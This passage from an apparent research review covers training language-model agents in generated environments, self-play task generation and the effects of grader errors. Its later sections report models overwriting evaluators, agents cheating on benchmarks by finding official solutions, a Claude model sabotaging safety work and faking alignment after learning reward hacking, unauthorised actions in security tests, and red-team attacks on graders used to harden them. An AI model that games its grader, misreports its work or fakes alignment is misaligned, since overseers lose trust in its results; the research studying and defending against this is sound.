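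Other studies make less closely matched comparisons. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports that agents trained in a language model's simulation did as well as agents trained on 80,000 real interactions with WebShop and ALFWorld. But the agents were also tested on those two benchmarks, so the result shows that a model can stand in for a known environment without showing that the training carries over to a new one.

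Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained a much larger model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 tasks in a single simulated computer-parts shop. Experts wrote the tasks and rubrics. The model's pass rate on unseen tasks in the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its score on the retail part of τ²-bench rose by 7.4 points. Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model gained a similar 7.0 points on τ²-bench as a whole, but the models and training differ too much to conclude that the two approaches work equally well. Mehta and colleagues also work for Surge AI, which produces such environments.

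Without a matched comparison, a laboratory can't tell how many generated tasks it would need to replace one made by an expert, or whether expert tasks would help more with the hardest problems. It also can't tell how much of the gain would have come from any practice with tools.

Developers are nevertheless investing heavily in generated environments. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage of training to better synthesised data and environments, because it left the training method largely unchanged. But many of these environments reconstruct real work done by employees and outside partners, and the company calls its model's ability to build tasks "far from perfect".

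### More environments, or more varied ones?

Training in very few environments can make a model worse. When Wang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model in only 10 environments, its benchmark scores fell sharply, probably because it overfit to them. The model improved substantially with 100 environments and further with 526, even though many of the environments seem to have had bugs. Two models that reviewed a sample of 100 found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, but the bugs blocked only 14% and 12% of the tasks.

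Returns seem to diminish as more environments or successful attempts are added. Zhang cites another system, Agent-World, whose average score roughly doubled over the first few hundred environments and then levelled off. In LegoEnv, increasing the number of successful attempts from 1,261 to 4,228 raised Qwen3.6-27B's score on AutomationBench from 19.8% to 32.3%, but increasing it to 7,065 added only 2.5 more points. By then Qwen's score was close to that of the teacher model it was imitating, so imitation itself may have limited further gains.

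These experiments mostly increase the number of tasks and their variety together, but one comparison by Jiang and colleagues separates the two. They added a new family of tasks, in which the agent must find and follow a business rule, while keeping the number of attempts fixed at 2,229. The student's score on AutomationBench rose from 25.5% to 29.5%, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

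More variety can also make results worse. When Kabra and colleagues added questions that identified people by rare attributes, the agent did worse on real questions. It could often find the right article for the added questions by copying the question into a single search, so it stopped breaking questions into steps. *Can a model choose its own training tasks?* covers how to adapt difficulty to the policy.

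### Where little carries over

Training in model-built environments can make models worse at declining to call a function when none is suitable, which BFCL tests. After imitation training on LegoEnv tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's score on these requests fell from 84.6 to 79.4 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 83.2 to 75.0. Every LegoEnv task requires the agent to change something, so the training never rewards it for taking no action. The score of Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model fell similarly, from 76.4 to 70.8, which they attribute to a format reward that penalised refusals.

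ASTRA suggests that adding irrelevant tools to training tasks may remedy this. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 52.5 on tasks with a missing function before training, 40.0 after imitation learning and 65.5 after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, Tian and colleagues added irrelevant tools to every task, so the agent had to learn which ones to ignore.

Training in Agent World Model's environments, which include neither web search nor browsing, also did little to improve performance on those tasks. On the web-search part of MCP-Universe, none of the three trained models solved more than 4% of the tasks. In the study of repaired websites, WebArena scores also rose by the fewest points.

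Results on long conversations were mixed. ASTRA's models improved greatly on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, but the scores of Agent World Model's models changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, and Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 63.3 to 54.1 after training on LegoEnv. Mathematics scores hardly changed. ASTRA's 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.9% on two years of a competition for American school students, both before and after training.

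## Can a model choose its own training tasks?

A policy learns most from tasks it solves only some of the time, and the set of such tasks changes as it improves. Developers usually adjust the mix of tasks by hand between training stages. In recent experiments, models have adjusted the mix themselves, with gains of several points over random or fixed choices. Some models have invented nearly all their own tasks. This has worked when a program checked the tasks, but in one controlled study, every training loop that used Python tasks collapsed without that check.

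### How hard should a task be?

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it needs at least one success and one failure. If the pass rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability that a group of $G$ attempts contains both is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a task has a pass rate of 2%, the probability that 64 attempts all fail is $0.98^{64}$, or about 27%, so a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success about 73% of the time. A group of 8 contains at least one about 15% of the time.

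| Pass rate | Mixed results in 8 attempts | Mixed results in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

People in the environment industry gave Barber and Denain similar figures. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested a mix of tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks can become learnable after some training. Once a policy passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might discard it and move on to harder ones. The likely reason is that the policy has less left to learn from the task. The formula doesn't explain this upper limit, since groups are mixed just as often at 70% as at 30%.

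A pass rate of 0% may also mean that the task is impossible. One founder wanted to avoid tasks that no attempt had passed unless a second person had solved them blind. Tasks near the bottom of the range also need an unusually accurate grader, since wrongly accepted attempts can easily outnumber real successes.

### A policy that resets its own training

*EnvGen* (2024) had a language model adjust a game world for a separate, smaller agent. When the agent was bad at collecting coal, the model generated worlds where the agent could practise collecting it. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had the policy adjust its own training environment.

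Their task is a puzzle in which several agents stand on a grid with holes, and the policy must write a path for each agent so that they all reach their goals without falling in or colliding. A generator makes the puzzles using three settings for each of eight grid sizes, from 3×3 to 10×10: the share of puzzles that are that size, the proportion of holes, and the proportion of puzzles in which an agent has to wait for another to pass. Each round of training went as follows.

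1. The generator made 4,000 puzzles with two agents, using random settings in the first round.
2. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on them with GRPO.
3. A program tested the policy on a fixed validation set and counted each type of failure for each grid size.
4. The policy read the counts and wrote the settings for the next round.

After three rounds, Chen and colleagues tested the policy on puzzles with three, four and five agents, which it had never seen in training. The table shows how often its paths were valid.

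| Who chose the settings | Three agents | Four agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.8% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Nobody (random settings) | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| The untrained model | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| The policy in training | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |
| The policy, with full details of the training method | 38.8% | 24.8% | 14.2% |

The policy chose better settings after training than before. Before training, its first set of choices dropped every grid larger than 6×6. After training, it kept all the sizes but made only 5% of the puzzles 10×10, and later 3%, because it was failing them too often to learn much. It shifted some of the puzzles to 7×7 grids, which were hard but solvable.

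A policy given the wrong information can choose worse than chance, as the last row shows. Chen and colleagues tried six combinations of information, and failure counts alone gave the worst result. General advice helped, as did a record of earlier settings and their results. The record worked better without the random starting settings, because the policy tended to stay close to them when they were included. Letting the policy summarise its own reasoning was harmful, because it then followed the summary instead of the new failure counts. The best combination also told the policy which round it was in and how long training would last. Adding the algorithm, the reward formula and other technical settings gave the result in the last row.

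People wrote the generator, the reward and the advice, and the validation set stayed fixed. The policy could change only 24 numbers, so it could not make the test easier or the grading more lenient. The generator is built on an exact path-finding algorithm, and a program checked every answer for eight kinds of error. Chen and colleagues picked the best of the six combinations based on results on the test puzzles, which probably makes 51.7% slightly too high.

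The results don't seem to support the claim in the paper's introduction that the small policy beat much larger models as designers, because the tables appear to score the larger models on solving the puzzles rather than designing them. With three agents, Kimi K2.5 produced valid paths 46.2% of the time, Grok 4.2 33.4%, GPT-5.4 32.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.5%, apparently without any training on such puzzles. One of these larger models might still choose better settings than the policy did.

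### Rewriting or repeating existing tasks

Most tasks don't come with numerical settings for difficulty. *Envs-FORGE* has a language model rewrite them instead. The system starts with 100 command-line tasks and estimates the current policy's pass rate on each. It then decides whether the model should make the task harder, easier or merely different, by scoring each option's predicted pass rate $\tilde{p}$:

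$$F = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde{p} - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

The score is highest when the policy would pass half the time. The system assumes that a harder version lowers the pass rate by 25 points and an easier one raises it by 25. For a task with a pass rate of 10%, the easier version has a predicted rate of 35% and scores 0.75. A different version of equal difficulty scores 0.14, and a harder one 0.04, so the system asks for the easier version. (It also chooses between staying with the same skill and moving to a related one, which shifts the prediction less.)

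The model rewrites a task's instruction, files, reference solution, tests and software container together. The system keeps the new task only if the reference solution passes the new tests. This shows that the task can be solved, but the tests may still accept wrong solutions.

Training on 100 such tasks raised Qwen 3.5 35B from 40.0% to 49.2% on one set of Terminal-Bench tasks and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another. The best fixed recipes, which treat every task the same way, reached 46.8% and 27.3%, so most of the gain came from having new, checked tasks. The rest may come from matching difficulty to the policy, but the researchers didn't run their system with the selection switched off. The 25-point shifts are also assumptions, so the rewritten tasks may be harder or easier than predicted.

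A policy can also choose which existing tasks to repeat. In *Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the policy reads its failed attempts and names the type of mistake, such as picking up the wrong apple. It then searches its history for tasks on which it made similar mistakes, and those tasks go back into the training set.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full system succeeded on 90.9% of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and 71.9% of shopping tasks in WebShop. Without the repeated tasks, the figures were 87.5% and 66.9%. That comparison doesn't show whether naming the mistakes mattered, since repeating failed tasks at random might have helped as much.

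The policy in Role-Agent also earns a bonus for predicting what its actions will do. The benchmarks still define success, and the system multiplies the bonus by the task reward, so a policy that fails the task gains nothing from good predictions.

### Self-play without human tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the human-written tasks. One model acts as both a *proposer* that invents tasks and a *solver* that attempts them, and it learns from rewards in both roles.

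The tasks are about short Python programs. The proposer might write a program that sorts a list and returns the second number, along with the input [4, 1, 3]. Python runs the program and gets 3. The solver then has to predict the output from the program and input, or find an input that produces a given output. In a third type of task, the solver is given several inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Python supplies or checks every answer, so correctness doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

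Before a task enters training, Python also has to run the program without errors and get the same output twice. The system rejects programs that use certain risky software packages. If the solver's average success rate on a task is $\bar{r}$, the proposer's reward for a valid task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

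A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes do, whereas Envs-FORGE targets tasks with a 50% success rate.

People supplied only one task, a one-line program that returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues say the loop could start without it. Training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. The 3-billion-parameter version gained only 5.7 points and appeared to level off on tasks like those in training, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 13.2 points.

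Some of the gain may come from learning to answer questions in the expected way. A related 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions scored 46.7 without any self-play.

Other teams have extended the idea. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents without human-written questions and reports results that match or exceed those of supervised training. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies it to models that read images, and its solver was still improving after five rounds.

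### When self-play collapses

Most tasks have no equivalent of Python to supply the answer. R-Zero, another 2025 system, uses the solver's most common answer as the answer key. This key becomes less reliable as the proposer is trained to generate harder questions. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the key's accuracy fell from 79% to 63%.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied which safeguards matter. They ran a loop like Absolute Zero on Qwen3-4B, with the solver predicting the outputs of Python programs. In some runs, their filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. In others, it admitted anything their software could read as a task. They rewarded the solver either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other answers to the same question. Before training, the model was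 right about 14% of the time.

| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| For matching Python's output | 71% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| For agreeing with its other answers | 67% | 0.2% to 0.7% |

Without the filter, rewarding agreement taught the solver to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. It earned nearly the full reward but got almost nothing right. With the filter, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding matches to the true answers, presumably because well-defined tasks gave the solver fewer chances to agree on a wrong answer.

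More surprisingly, rewarding the solver for true answers didn't prevent collapse. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays a number, so there was often no single right answer. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy language in which every program has exactly one output. There, without the filter, a solver rewarded for true answers stayed near its starting accuracy, while one rewarded for agreement still got worse. The filter therefore matters most in environments where tasks can lack a single right answer, and a simulated shop is probably closer to Python than to the toy language.

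A filter that admits programs it should reject can do damage that is hard to notice. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the solver's reward for agreement began to diverge from its real accuracy in training, but its validation accuracy hardly changed. Validation accuracy was still 65% when they let through 20%, but only 0.4% when they let through 40%. At the 40% level, a broader average over several tests was 33%, slightly above its starting value, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

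### When self-play stalls

Even with a perfect filter, the loop stopped improving. In the run with true answers, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old tasks until about step 440, and then hardly at all. In a run with the agreement reward, fewer than 1% of new proposals were still usable late in training. Admitting a few invalid programs after step 150 reduced accuracy at step 500 to 48%, compared with 69% for the strict filter.

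*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that loops generally stall when they stop producing new information that the model can learn. Loss of variety is one possible cause. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the outputs of the model in Absolute Zero became less varied during training. This happened more slowly with a fixed proposer, but the solver soon masters the kinds of task a fixed proposer writes.

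*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found another cause in much longer runs. Its solver proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. The goal was to solve as many of 3,323 fixed problems as possible, and the proposer invented simpler problems related to the unsolved ones. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer drifted towards needlessly complicated theorems. Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B", and practising on them didn't help the solver with the fixed problems.

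To fix this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, a Guide that scores each invented problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, so a convoluted problem gets a low reward even if it is suitably hard. Lean still checks whether each proof is correct. They estimate that the share of problems that training could eventually solve is 7% higher with this method than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

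After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes, so this doesn't show that it is better at mathematics in general.

The Guide also depended on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues did a long test run, read the invented problems, and changed the Guide's prompt whenever they saw a new flaw. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses people more directly by adding a few human-written examples to R-Zero's loop to guide the proposer.

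### Models that build their own training worlds

Absolute Zero turns each program and input into a single question. In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) have the model write a small environment that can produce any number of questions, along with the code to grade them. They argue that such a loop can keep improving a model only if there is a *stable solve–verify asymmetry*. That is, the model can write a program to find or check the answers, but can't reliably work them out itself on new examples.

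One of their examples asks for numbers from a list that add up to a target. The program first picks a solution, such as 8, 19 and 41, which gives a target of 68. It then adds other numbers and shuffles the list. Finding a solution in a long list is hard, but checking one only requires adding up its numbers, and the grader also accepts other correct solutions. Other environments use procedures such as sorting, which are easy to write as code but tedious to carry out in words. In both cases, the grader's code stays fixed once the environment is in use, so the policy can't increase its reward by changing which answers it judges correct.

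The system, EvoEnv, starts with ten environments that people chose. A new one has to meet four conditions:

- The code runs, gives the same question for the same random seed, and accepts its own reference answer but not altered ones.
- The policy reviews the code three times and finds no mismatch between the question and the grader.
- The policy answers some of eight sample questions correctly, but not all of them.
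- The environment isn't too similar to earlier ones.

The policy also earns a reward for writing environments, and this reward is highest for new environments with a pass rate near 30%. The policy's own reviews don't affect the reward, so it has no incentive to write code that merely gets good reviews.

The reviews are necessary because running the code misses many errors. Of 79 environments that had passed every automatic check, GPT-5.4 judged 35 to be faulty. A single review by the 4-billion-parameter policy caught only about a third of these. When any one of three reviews was enough to reject an environment, the policy caught 88% of the faulty ones, though it also rejected a few good ones.

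Shi and colleagues trained three models for 100 steps and compared EvoEnv with other methods. The table shows average scores on eight maths, science and coding benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| R-Zero | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| Fixed maths problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Fixed human-written environments | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
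| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

Only EvoEnv improved all three models. Training on fixed maths problems caused large losses, which suggests that the training settings suited that method badly. It is therefore safer to compare EvoEnv with no training, over which it gained 2 to 4 points. On the Thinking model, most of the gain disappeared when Shi and colleagues removed either the reward for validity and difficulty or the reward for novelty.

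In the run with the Instruct model, the policy's average score on its training tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because it kept writing harder environments. Meanwhile, its accuracy on 50 unseen human-written environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. A falling training score can therefore be a good sign when the tasks are changing, while a rising one can be misleading, as it was for LegoEnv.

By step 100, the policy had added 840 environments. About 68% of them involved number theory, which is easy to grade with code, so they were less varied than you might expect from the total. The run was too short to show whether EvoEnv avoids the stalls that Bailey and colleagues saw over 200 rounds. Shi and colleagues don't claim that the method extends to open-ended judgement or to environments in which an agent uses tools, such as the simulated shop.

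## What do errors in the reward do to the trained model?

Random errors in the reward mostly slow training down. Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage, because a policy can learn the pattern and get rewarded for wrong answers. But they don't always. In one careful experiment, small coding models trained with weak tests ended up about as capable as those trained with strong tests. The result may well be different for larger models, longer tasks or longer training.

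### Random and systematic errors

A grader's error is *random* if it depends on nothing about the attempt except whether the attempt is correct. Suppose a faulty connection makes the refund grader reverse one verdict in ten. The policy can't learn to cause these reversals, and over many attempts correct refunds still earn more reward than wrong ones. An error is *systematic* if it depends on something else about the attempt. For example, the τ-bench grader rewards an unconfirmed refund every time, so further training makes the policy more likely to issue refunds without confirmation.

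Real graders make many systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of them in *Checking the Checkers*. Programs that compare maths answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format, while model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

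Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when random errors stop a policy from learning. With a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and a false-negative rate $\beta$, the result depends on

$$J = (1-\beta) - \alpha$$

which is a correct attempt's chance of a reward minus a wrong attempt's. If $w$ is the share of the policy's attempts that are wrong, GRPO changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

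where $\eta$ sets the size of the training steps and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong attempts die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, wrong attempts take over.

This explains how a policy can learn even when most of its rewards are mistakes. If a policy that solves 10% of problems were trained with the contest tests that relied on a slow reference solution, about 62% of its rewarded attempts would be wrong. But each correct attempt would have a 98% chance of a reward and each wrong one an 18% chance, so $J$ is 0.80. The policy would still improve if the errors were random.

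In this theory, random errors affect only the speed of learning. Training ten times as long eventually cuts the share of wrong attempts a hundredfold with a perfect grader, but only tenfold if the grader gives any false negatives. Rad and colleagues tested the theory by flipping rewards while a 3-billion-parameter model learned Python tasks, and accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of $J$, as predicted. Because training runs are finite, slower learning can still lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored only about 15% to 16% at $J = 0.3$, compared with 20.8% with correct rewards.

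Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how well a larger model, Qwen3-8B, tolerates reward errors on short Python problems. For each group of attempts the model made at a problem, they reversed all the test results with a fixed probability. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than one point from 89.0%, and reversing 30% lowered it by two points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

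Other papers cite this study as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise, but Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish a general threshold. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group is also a fairly mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. At 30%, the average advantage is 0.4 times the correct one, which is smaller but still has the correct sign. When Plesner and colleagues instead flipped the results of individual attempts or tests, a rate of only 10% lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points, though they ran most of these versions only once or twice.

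Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 4 points when the rewards for 40% of maths questions were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

Some of the apparent tolerance to reward errors may not carry over beyond Qwen models, which are used in 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy. In another study from the review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark, because it could complete more than half of the problems when given the first 60% of their text.

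### When the policy can learn the error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to an otherwise perfect grader. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, were trained on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both answered about 20% of problems correctly before training and about 90% after training with the error-free grader.

| Error in the grader | What happened |
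|---|---|
| Randomly rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning; the model switches format |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower learning; Qwen switches to Chinese |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Progress stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Progress stops early |
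| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models found other ways to give correct answers. That isn't possible when a grader rejects every answer in some subject, so a model can't learn that subject from that grader.

The two words had different effects because the model learned a different behaviour along with each. Rewarding "Certainly" taught the model to open with that word and then do the sum, mostly correctly. Once nearly every attempt earned the full reward, the model had nothing more to learn from. Rewarding "python" taught the model to write code it couldn't run and make up the output.

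Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the pattern, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect grader would have given attempt $y$. A positive value means that attempts with the pattern are usually better than average. In experiments with many three-token phrases, when a common phrase had a negative value, falsely rewarding it tended to cause collapse. When a phrase had a positive value, the false reward usually stopped progress early. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear before the policy could learn to use them.

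The grader's error rate before training poorly predicted how much its errors would harm the trained model. In one test, the grader accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. In another, it accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at the start. The one-sided grader did more harm, especially to OLMo, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

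When progress had only stopped, using the correct grader for one step in ten undid most of the harm. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the pattern and learned to combine it with correct working.

These errors were artificial and the task was only arithmetic, but similar collapses have happened with real model judges. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten maths runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

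### The leaky-suite experiment

Weak test suites also make systematic errors, but these usually differ from task to task. Zhang tested the effect of such errors in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026), and preregistered the main questions and analyses.

Zhang trained two copies of the same model with GRPO for 400 steps, using the same 250 MBPP tasks, settings and random seeds. One copy was rewarded for passing the few original tests, and the other for passing the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+. Zhang repeated this with five seeds, then tested the models on 292 new problems, using the extra tests. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, but Zhang also ran the same procedure on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

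The weak tests inflated the reward. The copy of the main model trained on them earned 8.4 points more reward than the other copy, but scored only 0.2 points lower on the new problems. The upper bound on that loss was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Zhang graded the new problems with the same kind of tests used to reward the other copy, which should have favored that copy if anything.

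An attempt counted as falsely rewarded if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Failing the extra tests didn't always mean the code was wrong, because some of those tests were faulty too. Zhang planned to check only samples of these attempts, but the labels failed two spot checks. Zhang then classified all 2,821 such attempts from the main model under written rules. About 48% had code that was actually wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The estimate started at 69% and fell as Zhang excluded more cases in which the code was not at fault. The share was 45% for DeepSeek and 63% for Llama, though Zhang checked Llama's cases least thoroughly.

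A low-compute check before training predicted which tasks would produce false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. For the main model, 46% of rewarded attempts on tasks the check had flagged were false positives, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the false positives.

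The model lost little even though much of the reward went to wrong code. Zhang's explanation is that training mostly rewarded mistakes the models already made and didn't teach them to look for weak tests. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, and the share of rewarded attempts that were false positives rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. On the task with the largest persistent problem, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. A mistake on one task probably didn't help the policy earn rewards on other tasks, as the word "Certainly" did.

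The small loss is less reassuring given how little the models learned. With either set of tests, the main model gained only 2 to 3 points on new MBPP problems and less than 2 on the other benchmark, HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the improvement. The main model also finished 1.6 points behind on new problems whose original tests were weak. This hints at damage, but it may be chance, since DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern.

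Zhang later trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives. The DeepSeek result is fairly solid, but the Llama test had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points. Both runs used the same 250 short tasks, and the policies were far smaller than a frontier model. These runs show that a weak test suite can be fairly harmless, but they didn't test a policy capable enough to find better ways to exploit it.

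### Longer training, longer tasks and stronger models

A policy can take hundreds of training steps to learn to exploit an error in the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted eight biases in model judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, so a 400-step run could have ended before the slowest exploit appeared.

Exploitation can also grow after it starts. In a study of medical rubrics, a weak judge gave policies credit for more and more criteria as training went on, and the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges comparing the responses without a rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78% of prompts. A better judge can't fix this problem if the rubric leaves out what matters.

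Task length may also matter. *SpecBench*, a benchmark of long coding tasks, measures how much more often programs pass the tests that the agent can see than hidden tests that check whether the features work together. Zhang cites a finding that this gap grows by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. A short MBPP exercise leaves much less room for hidden faults.

The most damaging cases involve policies that can change the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a small model, Phi-4-mini, that could overwrite its evaluator. It first tried to cheat and failed, then briefly stopped trying, but by the end it cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks. Small models can therefore learn serious reward hacking when they have the opportunity.

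Among finished models, too, cheating can increase with capability when a benchmark leaves an opportunity for it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts from five agent benchmarks. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that all the compared models passed, it confirmed cheating by Claude Opus 4.7 on 24% and by Claude Fable 5 on 73%. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models mostly cheated by finding the official solution in the project's history.

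The trend then reversed, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 11% and GPT-6 Astra at 0%. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the reversal to better alignment, because the newer models may have had less access to the project history or the internet, and the models were compared under different settings. The figures show that a loophole that is harmless for one generation of models can matter a great deal for the next, but they don't show that cheating always increases with capability.

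### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking is a more serious problem if it also changes how a model behaves on other tasks, and *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports evidence that it can. According to a summary by Particle News, a Claude model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety work, cooperate with hackers and pretend to share its developers' goals. Later training on human feedback improved its behaviour in chat but left it misaligned in coding and agent tasks.

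Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced its wider misbehaviour by about 75% to 90%, even though it still hacked the reward more than 99% of the time. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came partly from how the model interpreted reward hacking. Training a model to do something it treats as against the rules may make it more likely to break other rules.

If that is right, many ordinary errors in tests may be less dangerous than deliberate cheating. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, and nothing suggests that the models had identified the tests as weak. Training might still have taught them bad coding habits, but it was less likely to teach them that deception is rewarded. This is a guess, because Zhang's experiment didn't measure wider behaviour.

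Developers still face this problem in practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic writes that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance, and that it is working to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. This is a developer's account of its own models, not a controlled experiment, but Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

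### Strengthening graders automatically

Fixing thousands of environments by hand would be slow. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to automate the work. The system first moves the grader to a separate container and copies over only the files it needs, so that the agent can't tamper with the rest. It then repeats the following steps for up to 15 rounds.

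1. A model that can read the grader's code tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It gets three attempts.
2. If it succeeds, another model studies the attack and changes the grader or the list of files that reach it.
3. A reviewing model rejects changes that alter the task or weaken its checks.
4. The system runs known honest solutions through the new grader, and all of them must pass.
5. A fresh model solves the task honestly, in case the new grader rejects a valid approach that the known solutions don't use.

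Relatively weak models, mainly GPT-5.6 Luna, made the repairs. Zeng and colleagues then had stronger models attack the repaired versions. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's attacks succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| State of the grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without extra information | Attacks using known tricks | Attacks after reading the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
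| Original | 93% | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| In a separate container | 94% | 30% | 18% | 96% |
| After all repairs | 91% | 12% | 5% | 63% |

Separating the grader from the agent blocked most of the known tricks, but the repairs mattered more against an attacker who could read the code. Without any checks on honest solutions, only 71% of honest attempts passed. Rajan similarly found that most model-written repairs to test suites rejected the correct fix unless the system checked the repairs against that fix.

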